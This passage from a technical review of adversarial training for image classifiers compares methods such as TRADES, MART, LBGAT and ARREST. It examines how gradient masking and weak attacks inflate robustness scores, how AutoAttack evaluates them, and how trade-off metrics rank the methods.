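*Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) argues that forcing clean and adversarial logits to be equal, as adversarial logit pairing does, lowers clean accuracy. It uses a weaker penalty that compares the relative sizes of the logits, and reports better robustness without that loss of accuracy.

Wang and Liu (2025) question the aim of invariance more directly in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with AT and measured how far 20-step PGD moved the logits of each test image. The logits moved less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. The opposite was true after standard training, with random noise in place of the attack. They conclude that AT learns agreement too well on hard images, which distorts the decision boundary.

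A simpler explanation for the measurement is that images near the boundary can fail even when their logits are stable, because a small change is enough to flip the prediction. If an attack changes a two-class network's logits from (1.0, 0.8) to (0.8, 1.0), the prediction flips with a mean squared change of only 0.04, whereas a change from (8, 0) to (5, 2) leaves the prediction the same despite a mean squared change of 6.5. The finding shows that robustness depends on the size of the change relative to the margin, but it doesn't establish that too much agreement causes the failures.

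Their method, RPAT, adds a penalty to an existing loss. It takes a point between x and x', halfway by default, and trains the logits to change in proportion to the input. If a logit falls from 4 to 2 under attack, it should be 3 at the halfway point. Wang and Liu added this penalty to three methods with ResNet-18 and averaged three runs. Each cell gives the change in clean accuracy, then in AutoAttack accuracy, in percentage points:

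| Dataset | AT | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.28 / +1.26 | +0.35 / −0.15 | −2.49 / +0.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.66 / −0.14 | +2.11 / +0.54 | +0.89 / +0.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet | +1.36 / +0.70 | +2.02 / +0.32 | +2.06 / +0.61 |

Clean accuracy rises in eight of the nine cases and AutoAttack accuracy in seven. The TRADES and MART losses still contain their penalty on disagreement, so the gains with them show that smooth change can supplement invariance without replacing it.

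Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, extend the idea to every layer. They argue that a robust network must keep its prediction under attack, while its internal response should change in proportion to the input. As part of their evidence, they greatly weakened or removed the training attacks on images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack of only 0.8/255 can make it misclassify. This hardly affected robustness, and suitably weak attacks improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on all other images greatly reduced robustness.

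RAAT uses weaker attacks on images near the boundary and adds a penalty on predictions. To compute the penalty, it makes two randomly altered versions of an image, such as different crops, attacks both and blends the results. The penalty pushes the network's prediction for this blend towards the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions. With ResNet-18, RAAT raised clean accuracy over AT from 82.92% to 83.69% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.56% to 58.53% on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack accuracy rose by 1.2 and 0.6 points. With WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of AT's on both datasets, and AutoAttack accuracy rose by 0.8 and 0.5 points.

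The method stays closer to invariance than its definition suggests. If the blend contains only one version, the new penalty is the ordinary one on disagreement between clean and adversarial predictions. A network whose features didn't change under attack would also satisfy the definition, since zero change is proportional to any change in the input. Wang, Ye and colleagues thus relax the invariance requirement on the inner layers but still train the predictions to agree.

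## Whether the measured robustness survives stronger attacks

The comparison of the four methods depends heavily on the attack used to measure robust accuracy. An attack may fail on an image that still has adversarial examples. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) therefore stress in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that any attack gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and that this bound may be far too high.

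### How a penalty can hide gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients lead an attack away from adversarial examples that exist. The network then looks robust under PGD, but the masking doesn't protect it from an attacker who searches differently.

One cause of overestimated robustness is a bumpy loss surface. Suppose an attacker may change a pixel value by up to 8 levels. The loss has a small peak of 0.3 at +1, falls to 0.2 at +4 and rises to 2.0 at +8, where the network misclassifies the image. If PGD starts at +2, the gradient points back towards +1, so the attack stays near the small peak and never reaches +8. PGD would find the adversarial example if it started at +6.

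Invariance regularisation is vulnerable to this problem because it measures disagreement only at the x' that the training attack finds. Training can lower the penalty as intended, by making the response at +8 agree with the clean one, or it can keep the small peak that stops the attack from reaching +8. AT has the same problem when its attack is too weak.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Masking undermined the best-known forerunner of the four methods. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained on both clean and adversarial images and penalised the squared difference between the logits of each clean image and its adversarial counterpart. On full ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, they reported 27.9% robust accuracy, compared with 3.9% for the same training without the penalty and 1.5% for the best earlier defence. Their attacks took at most 10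 steps and were targeted, meaning that each was designed to produce one particular wrong class.

A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network from the official code release. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class on 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, reduced accuracy to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The loss surface around some images was bumpier than in an ordinary network, so the attack needed more steps to succeed.

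Kannan and colleagues acknowledged this result privately but said their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released. The 0.6% therefore doesn't strictly refute the 27.9%, but outsiders couldn't check the original figure.

Mosbach and colleagues tested the method more broadly. On Tiny ImageNet, they attacked another released network and several that they trained themselves, again with a budget of 16/255:

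| Training | Clean | 10 steps | 400 steps | 400 steps, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released network with logit pairing | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Half clean, half adversarial images | 46.3% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Half and half, with logit pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| Adversarial images only | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Adversarial images only, with logit pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

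The released network is the most robust of the five under the weakest attack and the least robust under the strongest. Pairing still adds 4.1 points of accuracy under the strongest attack when half the training images are adversarial. When all of them are, it adds only 0.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.2 points. On CIFAR-10, pairing with fully adversarial training seemed to add 3.0 points under the 10-step attack, but it lowered accuracy by 0.3 points under the strongest attack.

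A penalty on disagreement can add real robustness, but a short PGD test can exaggerate the gain or even get its sign wrong. Engstrom and colleagues criticised logit pairing for training against targeted attacks, because these are easier to resist than untargeted ones. The four later methods train against untargeted attacks, which removes one weakness of logit pairing.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

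Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack to run with the same settings on every network, so that the score doesn't depend on how well a researcher tunes the attack. It consists of:

- **Auto-PGD on cross-entropy.** This version of PGD adjusts its own step size over 100 steps. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled, and then resumes from the best point so far. It catches networks that resist PGD only because the step size was badly chosen.
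- **Auto-PGD on the difference of logits ratio (DLR).** This attack replaces the cross-entropy with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. It targets nine wrong classes in turn, and catches networks whose cross-entropy gradient has vanished.
- **FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest change that produces a given wrong class, instead of the highest loss within the budget. It uses the gradients of the logits, so it often works where the gradient of the loss is masked.
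- **Square Attack.** This attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the network. It uses no gradients, so it can catch networks whose gradients are misleading.

The DLR loss is

DLR = −( z_y − max over k ≠ y of z_k ) / ( z_(1) − z_(3) )

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits. Take the earlier clean logits (1.95, 0.69, 0), with the first class correct. The cross-entropy has a gradient of −0.3 on the correct logit. Multiplying all logits by 100 changes no prediction, but the correct class now has a probability so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient to exactly zero, and PGD cannot move. The DLR loss is −0.646 in both cases. The targeted version in AutoAttack has a slightly different denominator but the same independence from scale.

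AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail. The table shows why it needs several, using CIFAR-10 networks trained with TRADES, AT and two unrelated defences:

| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
| AT | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Neural level sets | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
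| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The cross-entropy attack barely lowers the accuracy of the network with neural level sets, which is 81.30% on clean inputs. FAB fails completely on k-winners-take-all, where Square Attack does best. On the TRADES network, the DLR attack alone comes within 0.02 points of the combined result.

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks. For all but one, AutoAttack gave a lower score than its original paper reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded 10 points. TRADES's score fell 3.35 points, from 56.43% to 53.08%, and AT's fell 3.00, from 47.04% to 44.04%. TRADES's lead over this AT network hardly changed, which is good evidence that its robustness is not an artefact of PGD.

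The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. With the cross-entropy loss, replacing the best fixed-step PGD with Auto-PGD lowered average accuracy across 43 networks only from 54.84% to 54.00%. Switching Auto-PGD to the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%. Adding PGD steps alone is therefore a poor substitute for using a different attack.

### Inflated scores in some TRADES runs

The released TRADES network holds up well under stronger attacks, but other networks trained with the same method may not. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li and colleagues (2024) found that some runs produce much higher accuracy under PGD than under AutoAttack. In one unstable run, the network scored 28.72% under 10-step PGD and only 10.42% under AutoAttack. They call the problem probabilistic because it appears only in some runs.

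To detect inflated robustness, they compare PGD with Square Attack and flag a run if its accuracy is at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. PGD can use the gradients, unlike Square Attack, so it should normally be the stronger attack. On the released TRADES network, accuracy is 4 points lower under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy than under Square Attack. A gap of 8 points in the other direction is therefore a clear warning.

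The rule can miss serious inflation of other kinds. One network that Croce and Hein tested, trained with feature scattering, had 64.42% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 59.12% under Square Attack. The gap of 5.3 points is below the threshold, yet AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 36.64%. The rule is useful as a quick check during training, when AutoAttack would be too slow, but passing it doesn't rule out inflated robustness.

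Measured robustness is more likely to be inflated with a small β, a small batch, a high learning rate or many classes, so CIFAR-100 is more prone to this than CIFAR-10. A small β probably has this effect because it lets the clean classification loss shape the surface around x. Zhang and colleagues varied β from 0.1 upwards but measured robustness only with PGD, so their figures for the smallest values are the least certain, even though the dataset they used, CIFAR-10, has few classes.

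Li and colleagues trace the inflation to gradient masking with a measure called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC):

FOSC = ε · ‖g‖₁ − (x' − x) · g

Here g is the gradient of the loss at x', and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The formula estimates how much more the loss could rise within the budget if the gradient stayed constant. For one pixel value with a gradient of 3, a budget of 8 and a current change of 2, it gives 24 − 6 = 18. At a change of 8 it gives zero, because the attack has used the whole budget in the direction that increases the loss.

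A high FOSC after an attack means that the attack has not converged, as can happen on a bumpy loss surface. FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero, so it cannot detect gradient masking caused by very large logits.

Some unstable runs recover on their own. For the others, Li and colleagues suggest changing the settings, restarting the run, or adding Gaussian noise to the training images whenever FOSC exceeds a threshold. The noise probably helps by moving the images away from small peaks that trap the attack. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, repeats the diagnosis and remedies but reports no new test of either. It describes the wider problem of gradient masking as "still evolving".

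### MART under PGD and AutoAttack

MART loses far more than TRADES when AutoAttack replaces PGD. The best evidence comes from the released WideResNet-28-10, which the project's page on GitHub describes as trained with 500,000 unlabelled images. A list of AutoAttack results on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, gives both of its scores. The table sets them beside those of the original robust self-training network, which has the same architecture and also used 500,000 unlabelled images:

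| Training | Score in the original paper | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 65.04% | 56.29% | 8.75 points |
| Robust self-training | 62.5% | 59.53% | 2.97 points |

MART leads by 2.5 points in the first column and trails by 3.2 in the second. The two MART scores may come from different networks. The MART paper reports 86.30% clean accuracy alongside its 65.04% robust accuracy, while RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists 87.50% clean accuracy for the released network. A different checkpoint could explain part of the gap between the two scores, but probably not most of it.

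In the original tests without unlabelled images, the CW attack lowered MART's best score by 4.0 points relative to PGD and TRADES's by 4.4, so MART kept its lead. Later reruns under AutoAttack, also without unlabelled images, put TRADES ahead. MART's gains under PGD are therefore poor evidence that its emphasis on misclassified images makes a network more robust.

### LBGAT's lead over TRADES

Cui and colleagues tested the same WideResNet-34-10 networks under three attacks, which makes the effect of the attack easy to see. Here, CW means 20-step PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss. The table compares LBGAT+TRADES (α=0) with TRADES (β=6):

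| Dataset | Attack | TRADES | LBGAT | LBGAT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 20-step PGD | 30.93% | 33.01% | 2.08 points |
| CIFAR-100 | CW | 28.43% | 31.14% | 2.71 points |
| CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | 26.87% | 27.05% | 0.18 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 20-step PGD | 56.61% | 57.55% | 0.94 points |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 54.98% | 56.38% | 1.40 points |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 52.64% | 52.86% | 0.22 points |

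On CIFAR-100, LBGAT's lead shrinks from 208 test images under PGD to 18 under AutoAttack. PGD's use of the cross-entropy loss cannot be the only reason, because the lead grows when the attack switches to the CW loss. AutoAttack targets several wrong classes separately, while the CW attack targets whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit. LBGAT may be better at resisting the CW attack's kind of search without being more robust overall. Cui and colleagues don't report results for the four parts of AutoAttack separately, so we can't confirm this from the table.

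Even LBGAT's remaining lead on CIFAR-10 is doubtful. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 53.08% for TRADES, slightly above LBGAT's 52.86%. It also lists the same clean accuracy for TRADES as Cui and colleagues' table, 84.92%, so both TRADES scores probably describe the same network. If so, two evaluations of that network differ by twice LBGAT's lead.

With α = 6, LBGAT retains more of its lead. The lead falls from 4.57 points under PGD to 2.47 under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, and from 1.17 to 0.50 on CIFAR-10.

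### Which scores rest on which attack

The evidence for the four methods is uneven:

| Method | Attacks behind the original results | Source of AutoAttack scores |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | PGD with up to 1,000 steps, other attacks and a public contest | Croce and Hein, on the released network |
| MART | PGD and CW | The released network with unlabelled images, and later reruns |
| LBGAT | PGD for most ablations, the comparison with AT and Tiny ImageNet; AutoAttack for the comparison with TRADES on CIFAR | The original paper and RobustBench |
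| ARREST | AutoAttack | The original paper and the reimplementation by Zhou and colleagues |

ARREST's main results and ablations include AutoAttack scores, which are harder to inflate than MART's scores. But RobustBench has no entry for ARREST, and because the method has no official code, outsiders cannot easily attack the original networks.

Several conclusions about LBGAT's design are less secure because they rest on PGD results. LBGAT's CIFAR-100 lead over TRADES almost disappeared under AutoAttack, and the gains from removing the student's label loss and from using squared error are no larger than that lead, so they might shrink too. The learnable teacher's advantage on CIFAR-100 is larger, but AutoAttack might also reduce it. Waseda and colleagues also used PGD to compare layer choices for AR-AT, so the same caution applies there.

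### Attacks that lower AutoAttack scores

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. RobustBench therefore also records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. The largest reductions, with one more typical case for comparison, are:

| Network | Dataset | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | CIFAR-10 | 18.50% | 7.40% | 11.10 |
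| WideResNet-70-16 with a neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 7.08 |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 3.14 |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 2.53 |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 2.18 |
| WideResNet-28-10 with synthetic images | CIFAR-100 | 38.83% | 38.77% | 0.06 |

The large drops all occur in networks with an unusual component. MeanSparse adds to a trained network an operation that suppresses small variations in its features. The stronger attack replaces this operation with a smoother one when computing gradients, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For the network with a neural ODE block (a layer that solves a differential equation), the attack also uses adversarial examples computed on the original network without the block.

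Ordinary networks lose much less. The last row comes from MALT, a 2024 attack that ranks its target classes differently. MALT lowers the score of a larger network on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard by only 0.01 points. On CIFAR-10, adding an attack that tries many target classes typically lowers scores by less than 0.15 points.

The four methods change only how a network is trained, not its architecture, so current attacks probably can't push its accuracy much below the AutoAttack score. RobustBench lists no better attack for its TRADES, MART and LBGAT networks, but this evidence is weakened by the fact that researchers have less reason to design special attacks for older, lower-ranked networks than for the top-ranked ones.

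### Checks for a reported score

A reader can judge a new robust accuracy score with a few questions:

1. Does the paper report AutoAttack on the same checkpoint as the clean accuracy? The MART case shows how easily scores from different checkpoints can end up side by side.
2. Is accuracy under Square Attack higher than under PGD? If it is lower, the gradients are probably misleading.
3. Do more steps and random restarts leave the score nearly unchanged? For the released logit-pairing network on Tiny ImageNet, a longer attack with restarts cost 28.2 points.
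4. Does the paper give AutoAttack scores for several runs? Choosing the best run or checkpoint by its PGD score can favour exactly those with masked gradients.
5. Does the network contain random, non-differentiable or otherwise unusual components? If so, it needs an attack designed for them.
6. Do the compared methods use the same budget? TRADES and LBGAT used 0.031, which is slightly easier to resist than the full 8/255.
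7. Is the lead larger than the variation between runs? LBGAT's 0.18 points over TRADES on CIFAR-100 would not pass.

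## Clean and robust accuracy compared on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Most scores for the four methods come from different laboratories with different training settings, which makes them hard to compare. Waseda and colleagues provide the fullest comparison in a single paper. They trained AT, TRADES, MART and LBGAT with public code, added their own AR-AT, and copied ARREST's scores from its paper. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255:

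| Network | Training | Origin of the scores | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | AT | Rerun, no spread reported | 83.77% / 42.42% | 55.82% / 19.50% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | Rerun, no spread reported | 81.25% / 48.54% | 54.74% / 23.60% |
| ResNet-18 | MART | Rerun, no spread reported | 82.15% / 47.83% | 54.54% / 26.04% |
| ResNet-18 | LBGAT | Rerun, mean of five | 85.00% / 48.85% | 65.87% / 23.19% |
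| ResNet-18 | ARREST | Copied | 86.63% / 46.14% | None |
| ResNet-18 | AR-AT | Own method, mean of five | 87.82% / 49.02% | 67.51% / 23.38% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AT | Rerun, no spread reported | 86.06% / 46.26% | 59.83% / 23.94% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | Rerun, no spread reported | 84.33% / 51.75% | 57.61% / 26.88% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | MART | Rerun, no spread reported | 86.10% / 49.11% | 57.75% / 24.89% |
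| WideResNet-34-10 | LBGAT | Rerun, mean of five | 88.19% / 52.56% | 68.17% / 26.92% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | ARREST | Copied | 90.24% / 50.20% | 73.05% / 24.32% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AR-AT | Own method, mean of five | 90.89% / 50.77% | 72.51% / 24.18% |

All these networks were trained on the standard 50,000 images. More data and a larger network can raise accuracy far more than switching between these methods. The top entry on RobustBench, which uses 300 million synthetic images, has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

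MART's scores on CIFAR-100 look odd because it is less robust with the larger network than with ResNet-18, while every other rerun method gains robustness. With ResNet-18 it has the highest AutoAttack accuracy of the listed methods, 2.4 points above TRADES, but with the larger network it is 2.0 points below TRADES. Wang, Ye and colleagues averaged three runs of MART on CIFAR-100 and obtained 25.00% with ResNet-18 and 27.97% with WideResNet-28-10, so the 24.89% for the larger network is probably the unrepresentative score.

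### What clean guidance adds on each dataset

TRADES is the natural baseline for LBGAT, ARREST and AR-AT, because it also penalises disagreement but has no guidance from a clean-trained teacher or a separate clean branch. The table gives the change from TRADES in clean accuracy, then in AutoAttack accuracy, in percentage points:

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 |
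|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBGAT | +3.75 / +0.31 | +3.86 / +0.81 | +11.13 / −0.41 | +10.56 / +0.04 |
| ARREST | +5.38 / −2.40 | +5.91 / −1.55 | None | +15.44 / −2.56 |
| AR-AT | +6.57 / +0.48 | +6.56 / −0.98 | +12.77 / −0.22 | +14.90 / −2.70 |

Clean accuracy rises by 4 to 7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 15 on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy barely changes with LBGAT and falls by 1.6 to 2.6 points with ARREST. AR-AT is about as robust as TRADES with the small network but less robust with the large one.

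Clean guidance improves clean accuracy more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, partly because TRADES loses more of it on CIFAR-100. Compared with standard training, TRADES lowers the clean accuracy of WideResNet-34-10 by 11.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 21.2 points on CIFAR-100. LBGAT recovers 35% of this loss on CIFAR-10 and 50% on CIFAR-100, ARREST recovers 54% and 73%, and AR-AT recovers 59% and 70%. All three methods recover a larger share on CIFAR-100, so the size of the loss does not fully explain the difference between the datasets.

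### How large a difference has to be

The test images are a sample, so a network's score would change a little on another 10,000 images of the same kind. If the network's true accuracy is p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√( p · (1 − p) / 10,000 )

For a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about one point in either direction. At 25%, a typical robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, the standard error is 0.43 points.

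Sum, the clean accuracy plus the AutoAttack accuracy, is even less certain. An image contributes 2 if the network classifies it correctly under attack, 1 if the network classifies only the clean version correctly, and 0 otherwise. For LBGAT's larger network on CIFAR-10, these three groups of images make up 52.6%, 35.6% and 11.8% of the test set, so Sum has a standard error of 0.69 points.

Comparing two networks on the same images is more precise than this suggests, because both tend to fail on the same difficult images. Suppose each withstands attacks on about half of the test set, and their results differ on 1,000 of the 10,000 images. The standard error of the difference is 0.32 points, whereas it would be 0.71 if their failures were unrelated. This calculation needs results for each image, but the published tables contain only totals.

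Accuracy also varies between training runs because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. Across the five runs by Waseda and colleagues, LBGAT's AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.32 to 0.74 points, depending on the setting. With the larger network on CIFAR-10, AR-AT's lead over LBGAT in Sum is 0.9 points, about three times the standard error from this variation, so the lead is unlikely to come from random variation between runs. More runs can't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of test images.

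The gains in clean accuracy over TRADES are much larger than these margins, but LBGAT's differences from TRADES in robust accuracy are not clearly larger, especially since TRADES has no reported spread.

### What Sum rewards

Sum treats one point of clean accuracy as worth one point of robust accuracy. To see what this implies, suppose an attacker alters a random share a of the images that a classifier receives. Its overall accuracy is then

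(1 − a) · clean accuracy + a · robust accuracy

When a = ½, this is half of Sum, so ranking methods by Sum is like ranking them for a setting where half of all images are adversarial.

Few applications are like that, and the ranking can change with the share of images that are attacks. With the larger network on CIFAR-10, AR-AT beats a network with standard training only if more than 8% of the images are attacks. ARREST beats the rerun LBGAT if fewer than 46% are attacks on CIFAR-10, or fewer than 65% on CIFAR-100. Where a single successful attack does great harm, robust accuracy deserves more weight than the share of attacks suggests.

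ARREST and LBGAT have nearly equal Sums on CIFAR-10. Suzuki and colleagues report 140.44 for ARREST and 140.40 for LBGAT, a lead of four correct answers out of 20,000. In the rerun by Waseda and colleagues, LBGAT averages 140.75 and leads by 0.31 points. Both leads are smaller than the standard error of a single Sum, so they mean little. The two networks do differ despite their similar Sums, since ARREST is 2.0 points more accurate on clean images and 2.0 points less accurate under attack.

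On CIFAR-100, ARREST leads in both comparisons, by 0.39 points in its own paper and by 2.28 in the rerun. Its advantage there is more credible, although it comes entirely from clean accuracy.

Wang, Ye and colleagues also use the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which they call the Natural-Robustness Ratio (NRR):

NRR = 2 · C · R / (C + R)

where C is clean accuracy and R is robust accuracy. The harmonic mean is low whenever either accuracy is low, so it favours balanced networks. A small increase in R raises it (C/R)² times as much as the same increase in C. For ARREST on CIFAR-100, C is three times R, so a robust point counts nine times as much as a clean one.

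### ARDist and its curve

Suzuki and colleagues introduced ARDist to measure how far a method improves on the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. For each dataset, they plotted the clean and AutoAttack accuracies of existing methods and ARREST, then fitted a cubic curve to the points. They used 22 existing methods for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. A method's ARDist is its shortest distance from the curve, positive if the method lies above the curve and negative if it lies below.

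The table applies all three measures to the scores for WideResNet-34-10 in the comparison by Waseda and colleagues, with ARDist calculated from the published curves:

| Training | CIFAR-10: Sum | CIFAR-10: NRR | CIFAR-10: ARDist | CIFAR-100: Sum | CIFAR-100: NRR | CIFAR-100: ARDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 136.08 | 64.1 | −0.27 | 84.49 | 36.7 | −0.29 |
| LBGAT | 140.75 | 65.9 | 2.90 | 95.09 | 38.6 | 5.30 |
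| ARREST | 140.44 | 64.5 | 3.52 | 97.37 | 36.5 | 7.17 |
| AR-AT | 141.66 | 65.1 | 4.35 | 96.70 | 36.3 | 6.66 |

LBGAT has the highest NRR on both datasets. AR-AT has the best Sum and ARDist on CIFAR-10, and ARREST has the best on CIFAR-100. The biggest reversal is on CIFAR-100, where TRADES is more than 12 points behind ARREST and AR-AT in Sum but slightly ahead of both in NRR. The safest conclusion is that LBGAT is better than TRADES, because its clean and robust accuracies are both at least as high, which puts it ahead by any sensible measure.

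ARREST's lead over LBGAT in ARDist comes from the shape of the curve. Near ARREST on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy falls by about 2.2 points along the curve for each point of clean accuracy gained. An extra clean point therefore adds about 2.2 times as much to ARREST's ARDist as an extra robust point. The curve is flatter near LBGAT, where the ratio is about 1.4. This is why the two methods differ by only 0.04 in Sum but by 0.8 in ARDist in the ARREST paper.

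The fitted curve is so steep at high clean accuracy because it includes weak defences. Six of the 22 existing methods on CIFAR-10 have more than 89% clean accuracy, but their robust accuracies are only 29% to 43%. The problem is worse on CIFAR-100, where the only other method near ARREST's clean accuracy of 73.05% has 73.94% clean accuracy and 0.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The curve passes between the two methods' robust accuracies, at about 12%, so ARREST's distance from it is a poor measure of how ARREST compares with effective defences.

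Including ARREST in the fit lowers its score, since this pulls the curve towards ARREST and shortens the distance between them. But the fit depends on which methods it includes, so adding new ones would change every method's score. The curves also come from WideResNets, so they are unsuitable for judging a ResNet-18.

### A cheaper way to the same scores

LBGAT's gains over TRADES may be possible without a second network. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) shifts the network's weights in a direction that increases the loss before each loss computation, then restores them before the update. In *TASER*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) found that adding AWP to TRADES increased training time by only 16%.

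Waseda and colleagues trained TRADES with AWP at several budgets on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10. A smaller training budget makes the task easier and leaves the network closer to standard training. The test budget stayed at 8/255:

| Training | Training budget | Clean | AutoAttack | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES with AWP | 4/255 | 89.36% | 50.67% | 140.03 |
| TRADES with AWP | 5/255 | 87.76% | 52.63% | 140.39 |
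| TRADES with AWP | 6/255 | 86.79% | 53.92% | 140.71 |
| TRADES with AWP | 8/255 | 84.88% | 55.35% | 140.23 |
| LBGAT | 8/255 | 88.28% | 52.49% | 140.77 |
| AR-AT | 8/255 | 90.81% | 51.19% | 142.00 |
| AR-AT | 9/255 | 89.83% | 52.60% | 142.43 |

At 5/255, TRADES with AWP, which needs no teacher, is 0.5 points less accurate than LBGAT on clean images and 0.1 points more accurate under attack. At 4/255, its clean accuracy comes within 0.9 points of ARREST's, and its robust accuracy is 0.5 points higher.

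The example also shows why a single score per method can mislead. TRADES with AWP looks like a robust method with poor clean accuracy at 8/255 and like the opposite at 4/255. Its Sum hardly changes, so the budget mainly moves the network along one trade-off curve. A method improves the trade-off only if its curve is higher than another's, meaning it is more robust at the same clean accuracy.

At equal clean accuracy, LBGAT's advantage over TRADES with AWP is small. Linear interpolation between the scores at 4/255 and 5/255 gives TRADES with AWP about 52.0% robust accuracy at LBGAT's clean accuracy, which is 0.5 points, or about one standard error, below LBGAT. AR-AT at 9/255 does better, with 2.1 points more clean accuracy than TRADES with AWP at 5/255 and almost the same robust accuracy. AR-AT's scores call for some caution, because the same paper elsewhere pairs its 90.81% clean accuracy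 with 50.77% under AutoAttack instead of 51.19%.

AWP could also help the other methods. Suzuki and colleagues combined it with ARREST, which increased robustness but slightly reduced clean accuracy. They also compared ARREST with TRADES at three values of β, and ARREST had higher clean accuracy at similar robustness. This is a fairer test than comparing single points, but their TRADES curve doesn't include AWP.

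It is less clear that TRADES with AWP at a smaller training budget works as well on CIFAR-100, where clean guidance helps most. The published AWP result on CIFAR-100 used the full training budget and reached 60.38% clean and 28.86% robust accuracy, 5.9 points behind the rerun LBGAT in Sum. TRADES with AWP and random noise in the weights reaches 64.71% and 30.20%, which almost matches LBGAT in Sum but splits differently between clean and robust accuracy. Training TRADES with AWP at smaller budgets on CIFAR-100 would show how much of LBGAT's advantage remains at equal clean accuracy.

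### Unequal conditions

Cui and colleagues tested LBGAT on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031 and report 52.86% accuracy under AutoAttack. Suzuki and colleagues tested the released network with a budget of 8/255, or 0.0314, and obtained 52.18%. Clean accuracy is 88.22% in both papers, so the network is probably the same. The 1.2% larger budget seems to have lowered robust accuracy by 0.7 points. One would expect a drop of about 0.4 points, since LBGAT's accuracy falls by 35 points between no attack and a budget of 0.031.

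With the smaller test budget of 0.031, LBGAT's Sum would be 141.08, ahead of ARREST's 140.44. The ARREST paper avoids this mismatch in budgets for LBGAT but not for TRADES. Its list of results at 8/255 includes TRADES's CIFAR-100 score from the LBGAT paper, which used 0.031. The TRADES score for CIFAR-10 comes from RobustBench and probably has the same problem, because the related AutoAttack list on Ecosyste.ms uses the original papers' budgets.

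Because of overfitting, a robust score depends on whether it comes from the best epoch or the last. Wang, Ye and colleagues used the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under 10-step PGD for every method they trained. This treats the methods alike, but it helps those that overfit most, such as AT. Comparing final checkpoints would instead favour ARREST, because its finetuning is short.

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) found that earlier papers used different learning rates, batch sizes, weight decay and lengths of training. They warn that a drop in performance from poor settings "may be mistakenly ascribed to the methods themselves". When they retrained TRADES with better settings, it set a new record under AutoAttack.

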